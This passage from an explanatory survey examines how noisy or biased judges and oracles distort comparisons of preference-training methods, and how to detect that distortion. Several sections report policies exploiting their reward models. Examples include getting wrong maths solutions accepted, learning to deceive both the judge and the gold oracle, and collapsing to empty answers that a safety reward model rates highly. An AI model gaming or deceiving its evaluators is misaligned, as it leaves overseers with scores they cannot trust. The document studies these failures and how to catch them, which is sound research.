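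The same oracle can have different error rates for different methods. When the researchers used their Qwen annotator to label new answers during online training, GRA was 55.1% on the Anthropic data and 46.2% on Reddit summaries. With a different reward model, also of about half a billion parameters, GRA was 85.3% and 66.9%. They attribute the Qwen annotator's failure to its training on a fixed dataset, because the policy soon wrote text unlike that data. A comparison of offline and online DPO therefore needs a separate error rate for each.

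### Running a flip-rate sweep

Researchers can find out how much their conclusion depends on label errors by training each method at several known flip rates. The simplest version uses a fixed oracle, so that a flip rate of zero means no errors. Rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% range from a perfect oracle to one that is close to guessing.

For each pair, the researchers draw one random number between 0 and 1 and reverse the label if the number is below the flip rate. The 20% condition then contains all the flips from the 10% condition, and every offline method trains on the same mistakes. Online methods create their own pairs during training, so the researchers flip those labels as the oracle produces them. They score all the policies with the original oracle, without flipping its labels.

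Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds, and each method needs the same tuning budget. Two methods, five flip rates and three seeds make 30 runs, but the oracle has to label an offline dataset only once. It is worth running one version of rDPO with the true flip rate and another with a fixed guess, because researchers using a real weak oracle wouldn't know the true rate.

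The resulting plot shows each method's win rate against the flip rate, and how much the win rate varies between runs. Suppose method A leads method B by 4 points at a 0% flip rate and trails by 3 points at 30%. If the gap changes linearly, the lines cross at about 17%. The researchers can then report that A is better below that rate and B is better above it, which is more useful than a single ranking.

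Measured against human preference, the oracle's labels can contain errors even before any flips are added. If the oracle disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, independently flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of its labels raises the disagreement to 30%, 35% and 40%. The sweep then shows the effect of making the oracle's labels worse, but not the effect of better labels.

A second sweep should replace the random flips with the same number of patterned ones. For example, it could reverse labels only where the losing answer is longer, starting with the largest differences in length. If method A wins with 20% random flips and method B wins with 20% patterned ones, the oracle's accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the methods.

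## When training exploits the oracle's errors

A flip-rate sweep fixes the share of wrong labels in advance. In ordinary training that share can grow, because the policy moves towards answers the judge scores highly, including ones it overrates. Accuracy measured before training, on answers not yet selected for high scores, therefore overstates the judge's accuracy on the answers that training produces.

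Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its highest score to one kind of terrible answer, which makes up 1% of what the policy writes. On random pairs, the judge is wrong only when exactly one answer is of this kind, which happens about 2% of the time, so its accuracy is 98%. Best-of-N selection with this judge chooses a terrible answer whenever the candidates include one, which happens on 4% of prompts with four candidates and 63% with 100.

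Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how judges' errors grow during reinforcement learning. Small Qwen2.5 policies solved school maths problems, and frozen judges decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. With a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of wrong solutions that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 26.5% at first to 86% by steps 101 to 150. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, it rose from 16.1% to 47%.

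We can also calculate *J* from these error rates by treating correct solutions as wins and wrong solutions as losses. The 3-billion-parameter judge's *J* was about 0.54 at the start of training and at most 0.14 late in training. The upper bound assumes that the judge accepted every correct solution. On held-out problems, this judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

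The accepted errors can look ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang also trained policies with the correct answers as the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points of accuracy, so the judges were at least part of the reason it had not improved with them. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its training recipe may also have been a problem. The study has two to four runs per combination, and its judges evaluate single solutions, not pairs. It is a single-author preprint, and Wang discloses that an AI model ran the computations and wrote the manuscript.

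### Distance from the starting model

The damage depends on how hard researchers optimise against the judge, so they need a way to measure how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average of the log ratio in the DPO loss, taken over answers that the trained policy writes. If training has changed nothing, the divergence is 0. If the policy now always gives one answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

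For best-of-N selection, the divergence of the selected answers has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The compute needed to generate the answers grows in proportion to N, but the distance grows only with the logarithm of N.

### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to study what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. They wanted to measure small effects at many points during training, which would have taken too many human labels. So they took a 6-billion-parameter reward model, originally trained for OpenAI's InstructGPT, called it the gold reward model, and defined its scores as the truth. Many fixed-oracle experiments follow this design.

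The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in the main experiments, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as the winner, and the researchers set aside 10% for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised the policy against each proxy, with PPO or by best-of-N selection, and scored the results with the gold model. All the labels were correct by definition, so any harm came from the proxies' imperfect imitation of the gold model.

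The proxy's score kept rising with optimisation. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and are unrelated to the β in DPO. Roughly, α describes how much the gold score gains from early optimisation, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The score returns to its starting value at twice that distance and falls below it beyond that. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so the formula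 can't be right very close to the start.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every proxy and let only β vary. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

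The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. With only two policy sizes tested, this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit a proxy faster, and the paper mentions that other internal findings at OpenAI conflicted with some of its scaling results.

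One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Single prompts are much noisier than the averages. Still, most people would pick the sponge, and the experiment cannot count the gold model's preference for the pothole answer as a mistake.

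### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. If we select answers with high proxy scores, on average half of the gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. More noise makes that share smaller, but the average gold score never goes down.

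For that to happen, the relationship between the two scores has to change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy writes longer and longer answers until it reaches lengths the training data never covered, where extra text no longer helps. They think such errors account for most of β. The distinction resembles the one between random and patterned label errors, except that here training pushes the policy toward answers that exploit the pattern.

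Researchers can reduce such errors by collecting fresh labels during training and retraining the proxy. If a run covers distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds. That assumption fails if the policy's own data reinforce the proxy's errors, the problem Gauthier and colleagues set out to fix. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect online methods to do better than offline ones at large distances, simply because they receive newer labels.

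### When the curves cross

Overoptimisation can change which of two methods ranks higher even when the oracle stays the same. Suppose researchers compare two methods of training a reward model, A and B, by using the resulting models for best-of-N selection. A's curve has α = 1.0 and β = 0.2, and B's has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

| Distance *d* | Candidates per prompt | Gold score of A | Gold score of B |
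|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

A leads at *d* = 1, the two tie at *d* = 2, and B leads at *d* = 3. A researcher who measured only one of these distances could conclude that either method is better or that there is no difference. A peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, and B peaks at 1.6 when *d* = 4.

A is the better choice for anyone who can sample only a few dozen candidates per prompt, because reaching B's higher peak would take about 24 million. Researchers should therefore report the whole curve, or at least compare the methods at equal distances from the starting model and say which distances matter in practice.

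Comparing two methods at equal KL divergence from the initial policy is fair only when both optimise the policy in the same way. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement, and also to do the same damage. Some of PPO's divergence may be unrelated to the reward. A comparison at 5 nats would therefore make PPO look ineffective, when it only improves less per nat. When the results were plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

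A KL penalty doesn't remove the need for a curve either. In the same experiments, a stronger penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but the gold score at any given distance was no better. The penalty worked like stopping early, although this result may depend on the experimental settings. If one method has a strong penalty and the other a weak one, a comparison after 1,000 steps may only show which was nearer its peak gold score.

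Researchers can save several checkpoints of each policy and score all of them with the evaluation oracle. They should use separate prompts to choose which checkpoint to report, since picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the result. Reporting the score at a stopping point chosen without the gold oracle also helps, because in deployment nobody has a gold score to detect when the peak has passed.

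### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

The results from Gao and colleagues suggest that better proxies usually produce better policies. They also include weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If that were generally true, researchers could predict how useful a judge would be for training by testing it on fixed data.

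Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, and saved versions at different points in training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, on these rewards with PPO. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

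This result is hard to interpret because the policies were scored by three other reward models whose accuracies, 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, were each less than one point above that of the best training model. If a policy trained on the most accurate reward model lost, the experiment doesn't show whether the policy was actually worse or the evaluator just made different mistakes.

The paper's method of searching for the best policy also makes a paradoxical result likely. If accuracy made no difference and twenty reward models were compared, the best policy would come from a model other than the most accurate one 95% of the time. Repeated runs with each reward model would show whether the advantage of moderate accuracy was real. The paper also acknowledges that it used only one dataset and one reward model architecture. Its results are a good reason not to assume that a more accurate reward model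 guarantees a better policy, but they don't establish that moderate accuracy is best.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more convincing reason why accuracy is not a sufficient measure of a reward model. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO also respond to how far apart the scores are. If all the answers the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the ranking is perfect.

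They measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward over answers that the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score.

For example, suppose answers to a prompt are good, mediocre or gibberish, and the starting policy writes good and mediocre answers equally often but almost never gibberish. An accurate reward model gives them 0.51, 0.49 and −1. An inaccurate one gives them 1, −1 and −0.5, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong by ranking gibberish above mediocre answers. The reward variance for this policy is 1 under the inaccurate model. It is only 0.0001 under the accurate model, because nearly all of that model's range separates gibberish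 from the other answers, and the policy already avoids gibberish. The minimum training time is therefore about 22 times as long with the accurate model.

With a different starting policy, the accurate model would work better. If the policy produced mediocre answers and gibberish equally often, the accurate model would give them very different rewards, while the inaccurate one would push the policy towards gibberish. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost entirely inaccurate one, and that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

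These two proofs assume that every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, and all of the theory assumes exact gradients, which real training only estimates. The authors report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. But the theory only covers how fast training works, so an inaccurate reward model with high variance may still produce a bad policy, and may do so sooner.

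Reward variance could also affect a comparison between DPO and PPO. Ordinary DPO uses only which answer won, not by how much, while PPO uses the scores themselves. An oracle that ranks answers well but gives them all similar scores might therefore make DPO look better than PPO, and a different scoring scale could change that result. Normalising the rewards removes differences in overall scale, but it would not help in the example above, where gibberish takes up most of the range.

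Chen and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Their best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, but their best model for factuality gave less variable rewards. The comparison is loose because they measured variability during training, not across answers to one prompt.

### Small training judges and stronger graders

More recent studies avoid the main weakness of the accuracy paradox by grading policies with a model much stronger than the training judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question,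 and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies.

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight receive the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal.

The study also varied the form of the verdict. In the standard form, the judge wrote a short critique and then answered true or false for each criterion. In another, it gave the verdict before the critique. In a third, it gave a rating from 0 to 10. The table shows the policies' average scores across the study's four test sets; higher is better.

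| Verdict format | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 20B judge | 1.7B policy, 3B judge | 1.7B policy, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 0.270 | 0.289 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| True or false, then critique | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.407 | 0.426 |

In the standard format, the larger judge led to better policies on seven of the eight combinations of policy and test set. This advantage disappeared when the verdict came before the critique. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, having the small judge give its verdict first helped more than replacing it with a judge almost seven times its size. The paper suggests that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

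Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, and one average includes a test score with a standard deviation of 0.071. The grader also comes from the same model family as the 20-billion-parameter judge. If it favours policies trained with that judge, the small judge's result with verdicts first is more notable, but the larger judge's lead in the other two formats may be exaggerated.

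Zhang and colleagues also measured the judges' accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Ratings from GPT-OSS-20B were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also led to fewer ties between answers in every setting, which fits the argument that a judge needs to separate answers as well as rank them. However, the two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

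Ties don't fully explain the results, either. On the medical questions, putting the small judge's verdict first raised the share of tied pairs from 36.3% to 43.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but that policy still improved on both medical test sets. Anyone who had chosen the format with fewer ties before training would have chosen the worse one.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed the gold-model design more closely. It used GPT-OSS-120B as the fixed oracle to label training data for judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. These judges were then used to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges scored responses immediately, while others reasoned at length first.

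Every policy trained by a judge without reasoning eventually exploited that judge. Most reached their judge's maximum score while their oracle score fell. With larger judges, the oracle score peaked higher and declined later, but it still declined even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs had 90.0% accuracy against the oracle on fixed data, yet the policy trained with it also exploited it.

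Agreement with the oracle on fixed data did not predict which judges would fail. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, given criteria that the oracle had written, scored 89.7 out of a perfect 100 for agreement, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised. A 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored only 85.9, yet the oracle gave very high scores to the policies trained with it. The researchers read those policies' answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the oracle as well as the judge.

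The deceptive policies succeeded by the experiment's own definition of quality. A fixed oracle can be used to detect a policy that exploits the training judge, but someone has to read the answers to detect one that exploits the oracle itself.

Accuracy was a somewhat better predictor in Wang's experiments. Across twelve combinations of judge and policy, judges that more reliably distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer new errors later, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Wang measured reliability as the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, which is a form of pairwise accuracy. But three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters began with similar values (0.885, 0.842 and 0.829) and ended up very differently. Qwen came to accept about 37% of the wrong solutions it would have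 rejected before training, compared with 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

It is unclear how much exploitation depends on whether the policy is more capable than its judge. Wang found no sign that a larger capability gap made exploitation start later, but nearly all of those judges were at least as large as the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies the opposite case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy and the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. It treats a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones as the sign of exploitation. This definition is useful because it retests the judge on the answers the policy currently writes.

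### Tracking exploitation during training

Researchers can detect much of this exploitation by scoring the same answers with two judges throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It records the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. The training judge's score alone can't reveal exploitation, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge's errors.

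The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't produce the warning sign, which is one score rising while the other falls. A judge that adds half a point to every score only shifts its own curve. This is correct for a constant bias, but a bias toward long answers will raise scores more and more if answers grow longer during training. The stronger judge could also be wrong, for instance if it gives lower scores for a change that people would welcome. Diverging scores show that the judges increasingly disagree, but researchers still need a reason to trust one over the other.

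In some tasks, a rule can check whether the judge is right. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained models to operate desktop software and compared each training judge's verdicts with automatic checks of whether the model had completed the task. The changes over 75 steps, averaged over three applications, were as follows.

| Training judge | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
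|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | about 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

SeekJudge, the judge the paper introduces, led to the largest real improvement. CUAJudge and OS-Themis led to almost equal real improvements, although one judge's pass rate rose nearly four times as much as the other's. A large rise in pass rate that the independent check doesn't confirm therefore means the training judge's scores can't be trusted, but it doesn't show that the policy is worse than one trained with a stricter judge. To rank the policies, researchers have to compare the policies' scores on the independent check.

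## Repeating the comparison with a different oracle

Rule-based checks can rarely determine which policy is better at open-ended text. Researchers can instead repeat the comparison with a second oracle and see whether the same method wins. Because an oracle can both label the training pairs and score the trained models, researchers learn more by replacing the oracle in one role at a time.

### The two-by-two table

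Suppose researchers compare methods A and B using two oracles. They train a policy with each method on labels from oracle 1 and again on labels from oracle 2, which gives four policies per random seed. Each oracle then scores all four policies against the same reference answers. The table shows A's lead over B, in percentage points of win rate, for an invented example.

| Labels from | Scored by oracle 1 | Scored by oracle 2 |
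|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 | +6 | +1 |
| Oracle 2 | +2 | +5 |

A leads in all four cells, so the order holds. But under each oracle, A's lead is 4 points larger when that oracle also supplied the labels. A has probably learned more of what its labelling oracle prefers, including preferences that the other oracle doesn't share. The leads of 1 and 2 points, measured with different oracles for labelling and judging, are therefore a better guide to A's lead under a third oracle. Researchers who used one oracle throughout would have reported a lead of 5 or 6 points.

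If A leads in the left column but trails in the right one, the result depends on which oracle scores the policies. If A leads in the top row but trails in the bottom one, the result depends on which oracle labels the data, as it did for robust DPO in the experiments by Afzali and colleagues. Rescoring takes much less compute than retraining, so a group with little compute should complete the top row first.

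The leads in different columns are not directly comparable, because a less accurate judge shrinks a gap more. Researchers should compare the sizes of leads within a column, but only their direction across columns. They also need several seeds per cell. If each lead has a standard error of 2 points, leads of +2 and −1 from separately trained policies differ by 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, so the apparent reversal could easily be chance.

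Researchers also need to tune the training hyperparameters separately for each labelling oracle. A learning rate that works well with one oracle may cause overoptimisation with another, and the researchers could then mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for an effect of the labels.

### When the labeller also scores

An oracle that both labels the training preferences and scores the trained policies can count the effects of its own errors as improvements. If it overrates confident answers, training makes the policy more confident, and the oracle then scores it higher for that confidence. The method that learns this bias more thoroughly gains more from it, so the oracle's scoring error depends on the method, even if neither method favoured confident answers before training.

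A second model solves this only if it doesn't share the first one's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines judges related to the model that generated a student model's training data. It defines three relationships: the two are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same model family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges were biased towards students trained on data from related models. The paper also reports that this bias is harder to detect than previously identified biases.

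In that setting the related model writes training data, whereas a labelling oracle may only choose between answers that the policy wrote. A choice passes on less of the oracle's style than a written example does, so the effect may be smaller in preference labelling, although it could still accumulate over thousands of choices.

A judge's relation to the policies matters less if it affects both methods equally. If A and B start from the same Qwen model and a Qwen-based judge scores them, a bias towards Qwen's style raises both win rates and largely cancels in the difference. The bias doesn't cancel if only A trains on example answers written by a model from the judge's family. Researchers should therefore list every model that wrote, selected or scored text for each method.

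*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) shows how much a ranking can change with the oracle's model family. It ranks 23 chat models by how well each predicted an oracle's verdicts on 2,671 pairs of answers, with GPT-4o as the oracle in one version of the test and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other.

| Model under test | Rank with GPT-4o's verdicts | Rank with Claude's verdicts |
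|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o (an earlier version) | 2 | 7 (tied) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13 | 12 |

The test measures agreement between judges, so the high ranks of the oracles' relatives show that related models tend to give the same verdicts. The authors interpret these ranks as self-preference. Family membership can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank hardly changed.

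A similar pattern appeared when GPT-4o compared written answers. It ranked its own earlier version first, with a score of 68.7 against 66.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked Gemini higher. The gap is small and the voters used different prompts, so this is only weak evidence of bias. The paper suggests using several oracles to reduce such bias.

### Random and active selection under six judges

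Oh and colleagues tested whether online DPO learns more from carefully selected pairs than from random ones, and repeated the comparison with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. At each step, the policy generated several answers to each prompt, and a selection rule determined which pairs the judge would label.

Random selection drew pairs uniformly. Active preference learning (APL) first chose the prompts the policy was least certain about, measured by how improbable its own answers were on average. From these it took the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, the log ratio between the policy and the reference model. Both methods had the same labelling budget, but each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection.

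The main policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B. They were trained for 625 steps on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness prompts or on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with three seeds per setting. The judges were DeBERTa, the weak one; Skywork, a strong open reward model; Beaver, a safety reward model; and GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

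The experimental setup specifies that the judge supplying preferences in each setting also supplied the win rates, although the method section mentions a separate judge for evaluation. The study therefore has no results in which one oracle supplies the preferences and another evaluates the models. As a check that involves no judge, it reports the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

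The results contain 27 comparisons of win rates, each an average over three seeds. Active selection came out ahead in 10 of them.

| Judge | Comparisons | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |

Active selection therefore has no consistent advantage with any of the judges. Beaver's results are only weak evidence of an exception, because two of its three differences are about 1 point or less, and the third is 21 points with standard deviations of about 20 points for both selection rules.

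The stronger claim that active selection lowers the win rate fits the results from only some judges. Random selection led by 3 to 19 points with the GPT-5 family, and most of the DeBERTa results also fit the claim. The Beaver and Skywork results don't, and Skywork showed no clear difference between the two methods. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 judges might therefore have concluded that active selection does harm.

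The effect on benchmark accuracy varied far more. The next table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the policies trained on harmlessness prompts. The first number in each cell is for random selection and the second for active selection.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −11.54 / −0.88 | −5.33 / −2.07 | −12.35 / −0.39 |
| Beaver | −1.25 / −0.37 | +0.02 / −0.58 | −9.55 / +0.06 |
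| Skywork | +0.20 / −0.78 | +1.18 / +0.29 | +0.30 / +0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.06 / +1.18 | +0.48 / +0.71 | +0.33 / +0.79 |

Oh and colleagues write that policies trained with DeBERTa often reached win rates above 0.9 while losing more than 10 points of accuracy. This describes individual runs, because none of the averages for harmlessness combines a win rate that high with a loss that large. With random selection, the Llama policies lost 11.54 points on average, but their average win rate was 0.737, with a standard deviation of 0.387. Since no win rate can exceed 1, one of the three runs must have scored about 0.29 and the other two must have averaged about 0.96.

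The run with the low win rate may also be the one that lost the most accuracy, in which case DeBERTa's own scores would have revealed the failure. The Qwen policies are better evidence that the judge can miss a failure. Their win rate was 0.979 and their accuracy fell by 5.33 points, with small standard deviations on both, so the accuracy loss occurred in runs that the judge scored very highly.

Under random selection, Gemma-2B's losses were large with DeBERTa and Beaver as judges and absent with Skywork and GPT-5-mini. The standard deviations of 14 and 16 points suggest that only some runs collapsed. Active selection avoided these collapses, and the authors suggest that it may help stabilize fragile training.

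In one Gemma run with Beaver, the policy collapsed while its win rate rose. At the start, its answers averaged 206 characters. After 300 steps, 15 of 16 sampled answers were empty, and from step 500 all of them were empty. Its win rate was then above 0.70, so Beaver usually scored an empty answer above the starting model's. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, which may be why Beaver, a safety reward model, rated it highly.

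On UltraFeedback, Gemma and Qwen each lost more than 9 points on average with Skywork under both selection rules. With DeBERTa, accuracy rose in five of the six settings and fell by 9.42 points in the other, which used active selection. These results don't fit a simple division between weak and strong judges, and they show that active selection doesn't always have a stabilising effect. A reward model that is safe to optimise on one set of prompts may also not be safe on another.

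None of the GPT-5 settings shows a collapse, but better verdicts may not be the reason. With the GPT-5 judges, the researchers used one-fifth the learning rate and, on UltraFeedback, a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Either change could have made training more stable. Isolating the judge's effect would require using the same policy and training settings with every judge.

The off-diagonal cells would also be informative. Skywork could score the policies trained with DeBERTa, and GPT-5-mini could score those trained with Beaver. Oh and colleagues say they released their model checkpoints, so other researchers could add these scores without further training.

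### Two methods change places

An earlier study found that APL's ranking among methods can change with the oracle. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ways to choose answers for online DPO on Reddit summaries. Their baseline was passive online DPO, which labels whatever answers the policy produces. The alternatives were APL, their own method SEA, and XPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss to encourage exploration.

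SEA trains several small reward models on the same labels and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt, it picks a first answer that a randomly chosen reward model scores highly, then a second answer for which the reward models disagree most about which of the two would win. The reward models also label some of the training pairs, which reduces the number of oracle queries.

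The main experiments used a scalar reward model as the oracle and trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SEA did best at every size. APL learned much faster than passive DPO at the smallest size, but the two were almost equal at the largest. XPO slightly improved the final result at the smallest size but fell behind passive DPO at the larger ones.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini. APL still learned quickly at first, but passive DPO eventually overtook it. XPO was unstable at first but finished above passive DPO. With the reward model, APL had finished above passive DPO and XPO below it. SEA finished first with both oracles.

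These results support SEA's lead more strongly than they support any ranking of the other methods. A paper comparing only APL and XPO could have recommended either one, depending on its oracle. The reversal is less clear for XPO than for APL, because XPO had already shown a small gain at the smallest size with the original oracle.

We can't tell the cause from this experiment, because GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the source of training labels and apparently also as the judge for the reported win rates. The authors point out that the reward model is deterministic while GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are somewhat random, and they report noisier learning curves. The two oracles may also prefer different summaries. Scoring the saved policies from each experiment with the other oracle would help separate these explanations.

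### A large effect measured with a small oracle

The results for APL and XPO involve modest differences, which are the easiest to reverse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) swapped oracles while measuring a much larger effect. In self-rewarding optimisation, a single model writes answers, judges them, and trains on its own judgments with DPO. The updated model then repeats the cycle.

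In one control experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on safety prompts under deliberately adverse conditions. They used one oracle to help prepare those conditions and one to score the result, testing all four pairings of GPT-5 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. This table differs from the one at the start of this section because the model, rather than either oracle, labelled the training data.

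Final answer quality was between 50.5% and 51.5% in all four pairings, compared with 90.1% after ordinary training. Agreement between the model's own verdicts and the oracle's also fell from 90.1% to about 50%. Replacing an oracle changed quality by at most 1.0 point and agreement by at most 2.6 points, compared with the drop of about 40 points in both measures.

The paper gives a GPT-5 score for the ordinary training run but no Qwen3Guard score. The two oracles are therefore shown to agree only about the damaged model, and a reader has to assume that Qwen3Guard would also have rated the ordinary one at about 90%. The paper limits its conclusion to this one condition, model and dataset.

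Even a poor oracle can detect a large effect. With a judge that is right 65% of the time on both kinds of answer, a true difference of 40 points becomes a measured difference of 12. About 270 comparisons per method would be enough to detect it reliably. A bias in the judge towards the worse method would reverse the order only if it exceeded 12 points.

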